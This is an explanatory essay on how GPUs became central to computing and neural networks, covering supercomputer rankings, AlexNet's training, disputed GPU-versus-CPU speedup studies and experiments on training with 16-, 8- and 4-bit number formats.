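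Few people knew how to write programs with thousands of threads, so NVIDIA also paid for teaching. Kirk created a graduate course with Wen-mei Hwu of the University of Illinois, and its notes became a standard textbook. NVIDIA funded CUDA centres at many universities. Students rarely needed special equipment; *Graphics and Computing GPUs*, by Nickolls and Kirk, described the GPU as present in every PC, laptop and workstation, though only NVIDIA's GPUs ran CUDA.

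### Supercomputers

The G80 had no FP64 arithmetic and no protection against memory errors. A bit flipped by a stray particle may make one pixel wrong for a sixtieth of a second in a game, but it can ruin a simulation that has been running for a week. After feedback from scientists, NVIDIA's Fermi generation of 2010 offered 750 billion FP64 operations per second and error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the chip can detect and repair a flipped one.

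Large laboratories adopted GPUs quickly. In November 2012 Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, took first place in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, with 18,688 NVIDIA GPUs and a measured speed of 17.6 petaflops. Summit, at the same laboratory, led in June 2018 with 27,648 GPUs and 122.3 petaflops. The ranking uses the HPL benchmark, which solves a huge set of linear equations in FP64. Nearly all of that work is matrix multiplication, which GPUs do well.

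Günsch reports in *445.000 im Durchschnitt* that 293 systems on the November 2026 TOP500 list, or 58.6 percent, have accelerators, up from 276 in June. Eight of the ten fastest systems use GPUs, with four using AMD's, three NVIDIA's and one Intel's. But the fastest, China's LineShine, uses only CPUs. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) includes two other benchmarks. HPCG does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so memory usually limits it, and HPL-MxP lets a machine do most of the calculation in shorter number formats.

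| System | Main processors | HPL (petaflops) | HPL per watt (gigaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPL-MxP (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | CPUs | 2,198 | 52 | 22.0 | 7,923 |
| El Capitan | AMD GPUs | 1,809 | 61 | 17.4 | 16,700 |
| Frontier | AMD GPUs | 1,353 | 55 | 14.1 | 11,400 |
| Aurora | Intel GPUs | 1,012 | 26 | 5.6 | 11,600 |
| Fugaku | CPUs | 442 | 15 | 16.0 | 2,000 |

LineShine's designers had little choice but to build an all-CPU machine, because US export controls had cut the Shenzhen centre off from American GPUs (翁 2026, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*). LineShine comes within about 15 percent of El Capitan's efficiency on HPL and beats it on the memory-bound test. El Capitan is about twice as fast in the shorter number formats that matter most for neural networks.

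NVIDIA advertised in June that it powers more than 400 of the TOP500 systems, but that figure counts its networking equipment as well as its GPUs, and only 276 of the systems had an accelerator of any make. TOP500 (2026) recorded 27 new systems in November, the fewest ever, and the organisers believe that new hardware is going into AI clusters. Many of the largest GPU installations are probably missing from the list.

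### Neural networks on gaming cards

Researchers ran neural networks on GPUs before CUDA was released. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) cites work from as early as 2004, including a 2006 project in which Chellapilla, Puri and Simard used convolutional networks to read documents. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across an image, much as a blur filter does. *What Started as a Pixel Pusher Became the Heart of AI* (Peddie, 2025) reports that groups at Stanford and New York University had used GPUs to cut training runs from weeks to days by 2009. Dan Cireşan and colleagues then trained networks on GPUs to classify handwritten digits in 2010 and small photographs in 2011.

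Most computer-vision researchers paid little attention to neural networks until the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs to sort images into 1,000 categories. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), of the University of Toronto, described their entry in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network, now called AlexNet, had 60 million weights in five convolutional and three fully connected layers.

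Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet on two GeForce GTX 580s, Fermi-generation gaming cards with 3 GB of memory each. The network did not fit on one card, so they put half of each layer's filters on each. To limit traffic between the cards, the halves exchanged data only at certain layers. The third convolutional layer read the output of both cards, while the fourth and fifth read only output from their own card. The split network's top-5 error rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a one-card network with half as many filters.

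The competition counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet's entry had an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. AlexNet's entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of images. A single network had an error rate of 18.2 percent on the validation images, still far below the runner-up's. Within a few years most of the field had dropped hand-designed feature detectors.

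Training took five to six days. The layer sizes imply about 725 million multiply-adds, or 1.45 billion operations, for each image's forward pass, and including the backward pass roughly triples that. The 90 passes through 1.2 million images therefore required about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. The cards averaged around one trillion operations per second in total, a little under a third of their combined peak.

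### Four explanations

GPUs suit neural networks partly because of their original design and partly because of later redesign. A chip built to run one small program on a million pixels can run another on a million weights, and laboratories have since bought GPUs from three different makers for matrix-heavy science. But the 2004 Stanford result showed that matrix multiplication ran poorly on the GPUs of that year. It became the GPU's best operation only after the G80 introduced shared memory and later GPUs added tensor cores.

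Gamers had also paid for the chips. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million over two to three years, which is easy to recover by selling millions of gaming cards (a GTX 580 cost about $500) but very hard to recover from a few research laboratories. Dally's own stream processors had the programming model before GPUs did, but they had no consumer market and remained research projects. Hooker makes the same point about the neural-network chips of the 1990s. Games don't account for everything, though, since no game needed FP64 or error-correcting memory, and ATI had gamers as customers too.

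Software remains a reason for NVIDIA's lead over AMD, whose cards had similar peak speeds. By the time AlexNet won, CUDA had been out for five years and had libraries, courses and students who knew it. CUDA explains less about why researchers first used GPUs for neural networks. Chellapilla and his co-authors worked without it, and Krizhevsky wrote his own convolution code for AlexNet. cuDNN, the NVIDIA library that made such code routine, grew out of deep-learning work that was already under way. In supercomputing, five of the eight GPU machines in the current top ten use AMD or Intel chips, which don't run CUDA. Rewriting programs for those chips is feasible for a national laboratory but usually not for a graduate student.

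Hooker attributes the success of GPUs to luck, calling them a "hardware fluke" repurposed for a use that nobody had imagined. That seems about right for neural networks, since the 2021 article describes the G80 and Fermi as responses to scientists. But general computing on GPUs was deliberate, as NVIDIA had hired the inventor of Brook two years before the G80 came out.

### The hardware lottery and the long wait

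Hooker's essay calls this kind of luck the hardware lottery. An idea wins when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers developed several versions of backpropagation, the method behind the backward pass, between 1963 and 1988, and had combined it with convolutional networks by 1989. Neural networks took about two more decades to gain acceptance. She blames CPUs, which fetch data through one narrow channel and handle matrix products badly. She also blames LISP and Prolog, the languages AI students had to learn until the mid-1990s, which suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write.

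As a rough test, the table divides AlexNet's total of 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations by each chip's peak speed, so real runs would have taken several times longer.

| Hardware | Peak (operations/s) | Time for AlexNet's training at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer, 1989 (generous guess) | 10 million | 1,500 years |
| CPU, about 2004 | 8 billion | 680 days |
| GeForce 6, 2004 | 108 billion | 50 days |
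| G80, 2006 | 346 billion | 16 days |
| Two GTX 580s | 3.2 trillion | 1.7 days |

In 2004 the GPU was about 13.5 times faster than the CPU, a lead of seven or eight years if chips double in speed every two. That turned a project of years into one of weeks, but it doesn't explain a delay of decades. A machine 13.5 times faster than the 1989 desktop would still have needed 110 years to train a network of this size. For most of the wait, such networks were out of reach on any affordable chip, parallel or not. The hardware lottery could still have mattered during that time in a weaker way, because better hardware would have made smaller networks more convincing and kept more people working on them.

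Neural networks needed large datasets and better methods as well as faster hardware. ImageNet's creators presented it in 2009, and its competition began in 2010. Dally and colleagues call hardware the missing ingredient because large datasets existed by 2005, but they wrongly include ImageNet among them. The AlexNet team also used newer methods. In one of their tests, on small images, a network learned six times faster with a simpler nonlinear function than with the traditional one, a gain comparable to that from a better chip. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, kept the network from memorising its examples.

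The essay's evidence about later ideas is cleaner in one respect, because it compares the same idea on different hardware. Capsule networks, an alternative design for vision, run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, because their unusual steps don't reduce to large matrix products. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have been better with suitable chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls the lottery double-edged because hardware that speeds up one line of research can hold back another.

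*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) objects that hardware and algorithms influence each other, because researchers who write algorithms for hardware that is not yet common help create a market for it. NVIDIA's history supports this, since the company added FP64 (double-precision) arithmetic for scientists and, after 2012, tensor cores for neural-network researchers.

### Causes that arrived together

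By 2012 NVIDIA had a parallel architecture, gaming revenue, a mature programming system and good timing. Comparisons with other hardware only partly separate these factors, because several things differ in each case. AMD also had a parallel architecture and gaming customers, but it had fewer courses and libraries, and its chips were different. Dally's stream processors lacked both a market and a large company to improve them every two years. Hooker concedes that, in general, it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware.

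The later accounts aren't precise enough to make up for this. Dally and colleagues say AlexNet took two weeks to train, more than twice as long as its creators reported. A Google experiment in which a network learned to recognise cats using 16,000 CPU cores is often cited as proof of the GPU's advantage, but sources disagree about how many GPUs matched it. Hooker says four, while Dally and colleagues say 48. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), who did the GPU work, reported in *Deep Learning with COTS HPC Systems* that three machines could train a network of that size. The Google experiment does show that CPUs could train a large network for anyone with enough of them, so it is more accurate to say that GPUs made such training cheaper than that they made it possible. Measuring that contribution requires running the same program on both kinds of chip.

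## Timed comparisons of GPUs and ordinary processors

Three of the best-known early timings used the same GPU, NVIDIA's GTX280 of June 2008. One found it up to 73 times as fast as a CPU, another 40 times, and the third 2.5 times on average. In the launch announcement, bit-tech's *Graphics Evolves Beyond Gaming with New NVIDIA GeForce GTX 200 GPUs*, NVIDIA had promised 45 times the speed of a Core2 Quad on a protein-folding program, and "upwards of 140 times" that of some CPUs it didn't name. These comparisons used different programs and different baselines, meaning the CPU and CPU code that the GPU was compared with.

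### Early neural-network timings

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained restricted Boltzmann machines, two-layer networks that learn patterns from unlabelled data. Their baseline was a dual-core 3.16 GHz CPU running Goto BLAS, the faster of two heavily tuned matrix libraries they tried. The GPU times include copying data to the card. The table gives the time to process a million training examples, and the last two columns divide that time by the number of examples and weights.

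| Weights (millions) | CPU (seconds) | GPU (seconds) | GPU's lead | CPU time per weight (picoseconds) | GPU time per weight (picoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 497 | 38.6 | 12.9 | 843 | 65 |
| 4.2 | 2,987 | 184 | 16.2 | 712 | 44 |
| 36.9 | 93,586 | 1,376 | 68.0 | 2,539 | 37 |
| 45.1 | 125,381 | 1,726 | 72.6 | 2,781 | 38 |

Raina and colleagues attributed the GPU's growing lead to its ability to run more blocks of threads at once on large matrices, but that explains the smaller part of the growth. From the smallest network to the largest, the GPU became 1.7 times faster per weight, while the CPU became 3.3 times slower. If the CPU had kept up its best pace, the GPU would have been about 19 times faster on the largest network. Still, the researchers used a well-regarded library on a real task, and the GPU cut a run of more than a day to 29 minutes.

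The same paper understates the time spent on arithmetic. It reports that multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices took 20 milliseconds, with 0.5 percent of that spent on arithmetic and the rest on copying. But two billion operations in 0.1 milliseconds would be 20 trillion per second, more than 20 times the card's peak, so the arithmetic must have taken at least 2 milliseconds. A likely cause is that CUDA returns control to the CPU before the GPU has finished, so a timer that doesn't wait for the GPU stops too early.

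Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, compared a GTX280 GPU with a 2.66 GHz Core2 Quad processor. The forward and backward passes ran 40 times faster on the GPU, and the routine that distorted the training images ran 10 times faster. Their best network had an error rate of 0.35 percent on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, lower than any previously published result. Training it took 114.5 hours and would have taken about six months at a fortieth of the speed. A follow-up paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), claimed a speedup of more than 50 times.

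The 2010 paper gives few details of the CPU code. The team dismissed vector instructions because they could bring at most a fourfold gain, and called multithreading difficult, which suggests the code used one core and no vector instructions. Perfect use of four cores and four-wide vectors would have made such code 16 times faster and cut the GPU's lead from 40 times to 2.5. In practice, memory speed would have limited that gain, so some of the GPU's lead was real. The GPU updated up to five billion weights per second, and reading and writing that many 32-bit numbers takes 40 gigabytes per second. Even the newer Core i7 that Intel tested could manage only 32, and the best network, at 48 MB, was too big for any CPU cache of the time.

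In 2013 Coates and colleagues, one of whom worked for NVIDIA, compared their GPU machines with Google's cat-recognition experiment, which had used 16,000 CPU cores. They did not time the CPU side themselves. The experiment had run for a few days on 1,000 machines using DistBelief, Google's software for training on clusters of CPUs. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) describes that software. The Register (2013) put the cost of the 1,000 machines at around $1 million. Coates and colleagues trained a similar network of over a billion weights in a couple of days on three machines, each with four GTX 680 cards. With 16 machines they trained a network of 11 billion weights in about three days.

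This comparison is weak evidence about the chips themselves. If Google's cores matched those of the Core i7-960, the cluster had a peak of about 410 trillion operations per second, some 30 times what the twelve GPUs could do. Much of the difference between the two systems probably came from communication. Coates and colleagues calculated that sending a gigabyte of weights over ordinary Ethernet takes at least eight seconds, while processing an image takes milliseconds, so they linked their machines with InfiniBand, a much faster network. They also changed the neural network so that groups of neurons shared the same inputs. This turned the work into dense matrix products and raised each GPU's speed from 300 billion operations per second to between 700 and 885 billion.

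### Intel's fourteen programs

To find out where published speedups of 10 to 1,000 times came from, Lee and colleagues ran 14 programs on the GTX280 and on a Core i7-960, either tuning the code for each chip themselves or using the best available version. The GPU was 2.5 times as fast on average, using the geometric mean, which suits ratios. The arithmetic mean of their measurements is 3.6.

| Program | GPU's lead | Main reason |
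|---|---|---|
| Collision detection | 14.9 | The GPU's texture circuits replace a search with a lookup |
| Edge-preserving image filter | 5.7 | The GPU has circuits for exponentials, which take 66 percent of the CPU's time |
| Adding scaled vectors | 5.3 | Memory bandwidth |
| Lattice Boltzmann fluid simulation | 5.0 | Memory bandwidth |
| Matrix multiplication | 3.9 | Arithmetic speed |
| Fourier transform | 3.0 | Arithmetic speed |
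| Image convolution | 2.8 | Arithmetic speed |
| Sparse matrix times vector | 1.9 | The CPU's cache holds data that the GPU must reread |
| Monte Carlo option pricing | 1.8 | FP64 arithmetic, in which the GPU's peak was only 1.5 times higher |
| Tree search | 1.8 | Awkward vector code on the GPU; the CPU wins on small trees |
| Histogram | 1.8 | Threads compete to update the same totals |
| Ray casting | 1.6 | Scattered memory reads |
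| Radix sort | 0.8 | Small local memory forces eight passes instead of four |
| Constraint solver | 0.5 | Slow synchronisation |

The GTX280 had 4.4 times the CPU's memory bandwidth and, counting one multiply-add per unit per cycle, six times its peak arithmetic speed. The GPU's speedup was much greater than these ratios only for programs that could use circuits originally designed for graphics.

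The larger reported GPU speedups came mostly from comparisons with untuned CPU code. An earlier paper had reported a 114-fold speedup for the fluid simulation. Lee and colleagues used all the CPU's cores, rearranged the data in memory and added vector instructions, which reduced the GPU's advantage to fivefold. Across the programs, multithreading alone made the CPU code three to four times faster, and cutting the work into pieces that fit the cache made sorting and search another three to five times faster.

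### Objections to the Intel study

The team worked for Intel, the CPU's manufacturer, as critics pointed out. According to HPCwire, a supercomputing news site, NVIDIA's Andy Keane welcomed a competitor's announcement that NVIDIA's chip was *only* up to 14 times faster. He listed ten real applications with speedups of 100 times or more, and doubted that Intel had tuned the GPU code properly, if at all. But four of the 14 GPU programs, including matrix multiplication, were NVIDIA's own code, and they ran only 1.8 to 3.9 times as fast as the CPU versions.

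The GPU's age is a better objection. Anderson, Catanzaro and colleagues, in *Considerations When Evaluating Microprocessor Platforms*, point out that the GTX280 came out 16 months before the Core i7-960 and used a 65-nanometre process against the CPU's 45. That is almost a full generation, worth perhaps a factor of two, which might raise the average to five. It would not bring back the 100. (Bryan Catanzaro, then at Berkeley, was later the NVIDIA employee on the Coates team.)

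The blogger mrb complained in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth* that the study counted both multiplies and adds in the CPU's peak speed but only one of them in the GPU's, which it listed as 311 billion operations per second. He is right, and the study itself measured 364 billion on matrix multiplication, which is above the listed peak. This error doesn't affect the study's timings. He also scaled the study's 2.5-fold GPU speedup by peak arithmetic speed to estimate that AMD's newer HD 5870 would be 10.9 times as fast as the CPU, and 16 times as fast per dollar. That method fails for every program limited by memory or synchronisation, though his point about price is fair.

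Intel's timings also left out copying data between CPU and GPU, which favoured the GPU. Lee and colleagues said so and called their GPU results an upper bound. In *Where is the Data?*, Gregg and Hazelwood measured copying time for eleven programs on four NVIDIA GPUs and found that copying could make a run 2 to 50 times longer than the GPU's computing time. Sorting on a GTX 480 took 67 milliseconds, and sending the data to the GPU took 175. Adding scaled vectors took 43 times longer on average with copying included, which would make the GPU eight times slower than the CPU in Intel's test instead of 5.3 times faster. Monte Carlo pricing barely changed, because it sends only 32 KB and returns 16 KB. Copying slows faster GPUs by a larger factor, because it takes up a larger share of their total time.

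Neural-network training is one of the more favourable workloads for GPUs because the weights stay on the card and the examples arrive in large batches. Raina and colleagues could therefore include the time spent copying data and still report that the GPU was 73 times faster.

### Sparse problems

In *On the Limits of GPU Acceleration*, Vuduc, Chandramowlishwaran and colleagues studied scientific programs that are less regular than matrix products but not completely irregular. The Georgia Tech group, whose funders included Intel, concluded that one GPU performed about as well as one or two quad-core CPUs and used roughly similar power.

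Their first case was solving equations whose matrix is mostly zeros by repeatedly multiplying it by a vector. A GTX 285 did this 1.5 to 2.3 times as fast as two CPUs, but only after the program had rearranged the matrix and copied it to the card. Let R and T be the speeds of rearranging and copying, and C and G the speeds at which the CPU and GPU work through the matrix. The GPU comes out ahead once the number of multiplications exceeds

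(1/R + 1/T) / (1/C − 1/G).

The GPU breaks even after 105 solver iterations, assuming that the two steps of moving the matrix to the GPU run at 0.5 and 1 gigabytes per second, and that multiplication runs at 24 on the CPU and 76 on the GPU. The published figure for a twofold gain is about 840 iterations, although the same formula gives about 390. Typical solvers need a few hundred, so the programmer may not know in advance whether the GPU will save time. Building the matrix on the GPU would remove the copying.

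A second case, a direct solver, ran at most three times faster on a GPU than on one CPU core. The group expected all eight cores together to match the GPU but had not yet timed them. The third case, a method for calculating the forces among many particles, best shows how much the measured speedup depends on the baseline. One GPU was 32.5 times faster than an untuned program on one CPU core, and two GPUs were 60.3 times faster. The same program, tuned for the CPUs and run on all eight cores, was 54.9 times faster than the untuned version on one core. A paper that reported only the GPU figures would have been accurate but would have misled readers about the chips.

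### What a fair comparison needs

Anderson and colleagues argue that the two camps were answering different questions. A scientist with an old sequential program wants to know how much faster a rewrite will make it, so a 100-fold speedup is real to them even if a rewrite for the CPU would have delivered much of it. A chip designer wants to know how much of the speedup comes from the hardware. In a speech-recognition example they cite, a scientist moving from one core of a Core i7 to a GTX280 would gain a factor of 10.5. Four cores running their own best algorithm were 3.4 times faster than one, so the GPU was 3.1 times faster than the whole CPU.

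A comparison that answers the designer's question needs equally careful tuning of both processors, and each may need a different algorithm. Its report should give their release dates, manufacturing processes, power and price. It should also include the test data, because the choice of storage format alone can change the speed of a sparse multiplication 35-fold on the same GPU. Lee and colleagues published neither their data nor their code. Gregg and Hazelwood would also have the report state which data move between CPU and GPU, and when.

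### After both sides gained matrix units

In 2010 the GPU was only 3.9 times as fast as the CPU at matrix multiplication. Since then GPUs have gained tensor cores, and CPU makers have followed with matrix instructions such as Intel's AMX, which multiplies tiles of 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and Arm's SME. *DualPace* (Lin, Wu and Chow, 2026) cites measurements of AMX from LIA, a system that splits language models between CPU and GPU. On Intel's Sapphire Rapids server chip, AMX reached 20 trillion operations per second, up to 4.5 times the rate of ordinary vector instructions (AVX-512). The table restates LIA's comparison with NVIDIA's H100 as GPU leads, next to Intel's comparison.

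| Work | GTX280 against Core i7-960 | H100 against Sapphire Rapids |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, CPU using its matrix unit | – | 9 to 25 |
| Matrix multiplication, CPU using vector instructions | 3.9 | up to about 40 to 110 |
| Work limited by memory | 5.0 to 5.3 | 3 to 7 |

For work limited by memory, the speed gap between GPUs and CPUs is about the same as it was in 2010. Nearly all the growth in the GPU's lead has been in matrix multiplication. A 100-fold lead over tuned CPU code was a myth in 2010, but it is now roughly true for matrix multiplication if the CPU lacks a matrix unit.

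Lin and colleagues got consistent results in their own timings. They ran the main matrix steps of Llama 3.1 8B on a 12-core Xeon and on an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, for 1 to 1,024 tokens at a time. The CPU was up to nearly 100 times slower with AVX-512 and about 10 times slower with AMX. For the attention step of decode, which mostly reads memory, the two were comparable with one request and within roughly a factor of ten at larger batches. The CPU code was properly tuned, unlike that in most of the early papers, but a 12-core server chip is small compared with a top gaming card, so the tenfold gap reflects size as well as design.

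CPU software still matters as much as it did for Lee and colleagues. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 7B on one Xeon with several popular programs, and the slowest of the three they describe took twice as long as Intel's own. They were studying secure enclaves, which hide data from the cloud provider, and found that a CPU with AMX can cost less per unit of work in an enclave than an H100. The H100 is much faster, but a customer with few requests may not be able to keep it busy.

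A CPU can also be useful alongside a GPU. When requests no longer fit in the GPU's memory, DualPace keeps their key-value caches in the server's main memory and decodes those requests on the CPU. On workloads that consist mostly of decoding, this raised throughput by 11.5 to 90.6 percent at the same latency, compared with vLLM, a widely used GPU serving program.

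## Experiments on how few bits neural networks need

The matrix units that widened the GPU's lead over CPUs work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. They are useful only if a network trained on these short numbers is about as good as one trained on longer ones. Researchers test this by training the same model twice, in two number formats, and comparing the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) or the accuracy on test questions.

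### What shorter numbers save

A floating-point number's digits are called its significand, which is the stored fraction plus a leading 1 that isn't stored. To multiply two numbers, a chip adds their exponents and multiplies their significands, so the square rule for multipliers applies only to the significand. The rule holds roughly for the multiplier's size as well as its energy use. In the table, E4M3 means four exponent bits and three fraction bits.

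| Format | Exponent bits | Significand bits | Significand squared | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 11 | 53 | 2,809 | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| FP32 | 8 | 24 | 576 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 11 | 121 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 3 | 9 | 57,344 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 4 | 16 | 448 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

WikiChip uses the figures 576, 121 and 64 to explain why Google chose BF16 for its TPUs. Google engineers Wang and Kanwar (2019) write in *BFloat16* that a BF16 multiplier is about half the size of an FP16 one and an eighth the size of an FP32 one, close to the ratios in the table.

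Shorter number formats speed up chips by less than they shrink the multipliers. Compared with BF16, FP8 makes the multipliers 4 times smaller and FP4 makes them 16 times smaller. NVIDIA's report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) rates Blackwell's tensor cores as twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16 and four times as fast in FP4, or six times on the later GB300 version. A likely reason is that the registers and wires feeding the multipliers carry a fixed number of bits per clock cycle, so halving the width of each number only doubles how many arrive. Even so, Dally attributes a factor of 16 to 32 in NVIDIA's gains since 2012 to shorter formats.

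Halving the width of the numbers also halves memory traffic. Wang and Kanwar converted most of Google's sample TPU models to store more of their values in BF16, and the models ran 4 to 47 percent faster, 14 percent on average. The TPU's matrix unit already multiplies in BF16, so these gains came mainly from storing and moving shorter numbers.

### Why range matters more than precision

Neural networks tolerate rounding partly because training already relies on approximations. Each step estimates the gradient, which shows how to change each weight, from a small random batch of examples. Rounding errors in a long sum also partly cancel. This tolerance is why some laboratories are trying to compute with analogue signals, which are accurate to only a few bits.

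Networks tolerate limited range much less well than limited precision. A slightly wrong gradient still pushes its weight in the right direction, but a gradient too small for the format becomes zero and the weight doesn't move. The smallest positive FP16 value is 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006. In a Mandarin speech recogniser, about 5 percent of the weight gradients were smaller than that.

BF16 has FP32's range but only about three decimal digits of precision. For example, 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048 are consecutive BF16 numbers (*what is bfloat16 arithmetic*, 2020). *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes the second TPU, from 2017, as the first neural-network accelerator to depart from the standard floating-point formats. Google had found that its networks needed range more than precision.

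### Sixteen bits

In *Mixed Precision Training* (2017), Narang, Diamos and colleagues at Baidu and NVIDIA trained networks, including the speech recogniser, in FP16 with three safeguards.

The first was to add up products in FP32. Suppose a program adds 4,096 ones in FP16. The total stops at 2,048, because the gap between neighbouring FP16 numbers becomes two there and adding one more rounds back to 2,048. In BF16 it would stop at 256. Tensor cores and TPUs therefore multiply short numbers but keep the running total in FP32.

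Another safeguard was an FP32 master copy of the weights. The next FP16 number above 1 is about 1.001, so adding 0.0001 to an FP16 weight of 1 leaves it at 1, however many times the update is repeated. With a master copy, the weight reaches 1.0005 after five updates, and the FP16 version used for the matrix products then rounds to 1.001. Without the master copy, the speech recogniser's accuracy was 80 percent worse in relative terms.

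The last was loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a constant before the backward pass. This multiplies every gradient by the same factor, which lifts small ones into FP16's range. The program divides the factor out before it updates the weights. An object-detection network failed to train in FP16 without loss scaling, but with a factor of 8 it scored 77.1 percent, compared with 76.9 percent in FP32.

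With these safeguards, FP16 matched FP32 on every kind of network the group tried. AlexNet classified 56.9 percent of images correctly with FP16 and 56.8 percent with FP32, while ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier, scored 76.0 and 75.9 percent. Training also needed roughly half as much memory, because most of that memory holds activations, the outputs that layers pass on, rather than weights. BF16 usually removes the need for loss scaling, which made it easier to adopt.

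### Eight bits

Eight bits are too few for one floating-point format to suit every purpose. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022), by Micikevicius, Stosic and other engineers at NVIDIA, Arm and Intel, proposed E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2, which has more range, for gradients. Software also multiplies each table of numbers by its own scale factor so that the largest entry is near the top of the format's range.

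The group simulated FP8 by rounding the inputs of each matrix product to FP8 values and doing the arithmetic in 16 bits. Most image classifiers matched their 16-bit versions, although the accuracy of MobileNet v2, a small network for phones, fell from 71.7 to 71.0 percent. For language models the group reported perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. In five GPT models with 126 million to 175 billion weights, FP8 raised perplexity by 0.03 to 0.10, for example from 6.65 to 6.68 in the largest. The group attributed these differences to noise between runs, but perplexity rose in all five models, so a very small real penalty seems more likely.

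The Chinese company DeepSeek used FP8 to train DeepSeek-V3, a large model it released in December 2024. NVIDIA then followed DeepSeek's method for the FP8 baseline in its own 4-bit experiments.

### A formula for the best width

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, looked for the width that gives the best model for a fixed amount of computing. They trained 465 language models of 30 to 220 million weights at 3 to 16 bits and fitted a formula to the losses. Standard scaling laws predict the loss from the number of weights N and the number of training tokens. Kumar and colleagues replaced N with an effective number of weights,

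N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³,

where P is the number of bits and γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The cube is there because weights, activations and attention each lose information separately.

A γ of about 4 reproduces their main conclusions. In the table, cost is proportional to the number of weights times the bits per weight, as they assumed.

| Bits | Effective share of the weights | Model size for the same loss (16-bit = 1) | Training cost (16-bit = 1) |
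|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 65% | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 25% | 3.7 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 15% | 6.4 | 1.21 |

Training takes the least compute at 7.6 bits, in line with Kumar and colleagues' estimate of 7 to 8. At four bits, the larger model needed uses up nearly all the saving, and below that, training takes more compute than in 16 bits. They concluded that the move to shorter formats might have to stop before going below four bits.

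The result depends on the hardware, because the cost column assumes that speed doubles each time the width halves. On a GB300, where FP4 is rated six times as fast as BF16, the 4-bit cost would be 0.62, lower than the 8-bit cost of 0.73. The experiments rounded only the forward pass, mostly to integers, and the largest model used to check the formula had 1.7 billion weights. FP4 did better than the integer formula predicted. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes a different formula, fitted to floating-point runs, in which rounding adds a separate error term instead of reducing the model's effective size.

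### Four bits with a shared scale

An FP4 number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format makes so few values usable by giving every block of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale. If the largest number in a block is 0.30, the scale is 0.05, so 0.30 becomes 6. A value of 0.13 becomes 2.6, which rounds to 3 and decodes as 0.15, while 0.01 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. The scales add half a bit per number. MXFP4, an industry standard, shares each scale among 32 numbers and requires the scale to be a power of two. The largest number in a block therefore often becomes much less than 6, which leaves some of the eight values unused.

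One very large number still makes a block inaccurate, because it pushes the others towards zero. NVIDIA's recipe therefore mixes groups of 16 numbers with a Hadamard transform, which replaces them with their scaled sums and differences. In a four-number version, (8, 0, 0, 0) becomes (4, 4, 4, 4). The program transforms both matrices, and the two transforms cancel when the matrices are multiplied.

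Gradients need a different kind of rounding. If 0.3 always rounds to 0.5, thousands of small gradients are all wrong in the same direction. Stochastic rounding sends 0.3 to 0.5 60 percent of the time and to 0 the other 40 percent, so the average is still 0.3.

For the 2025 report, NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and again in FP8. The NVFP4 run's loss stayed within 1 percent of the FP8 run's for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5 percent higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58 percent and the FP8 model 62.62 percent. The differences were larger on other tests. The NVFP4 model scored 3.2 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 2.5 and 3.2 points lower on two programming tests. NVIDIA suspects that noise explains the programming results.

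"Four-bit training" is a loose name for this method because NVIDIA kept the master weights in FP32, attention scores in at least 16 bits, and about 16 percent of the linear layers (the ones that multiply by stored weights) in BF16. When NVIDIA put every linear layer into FP4, training broke down.

### Four-bit training in 2026

NVIDIA has since used NVFP4 to train models for release, including Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion weights. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest, which has 550 billion weights, uses 55 billion of them for any one token, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. A second full run in BF16 would have been too expensive, so NVIDIA branched off from the NVFP4 run at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continued each branch in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. By the end of the branches, the NVFP4 loss was higher than the BF16 loss by 0.33, 0.34 and 0.03 percent,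 respectively.

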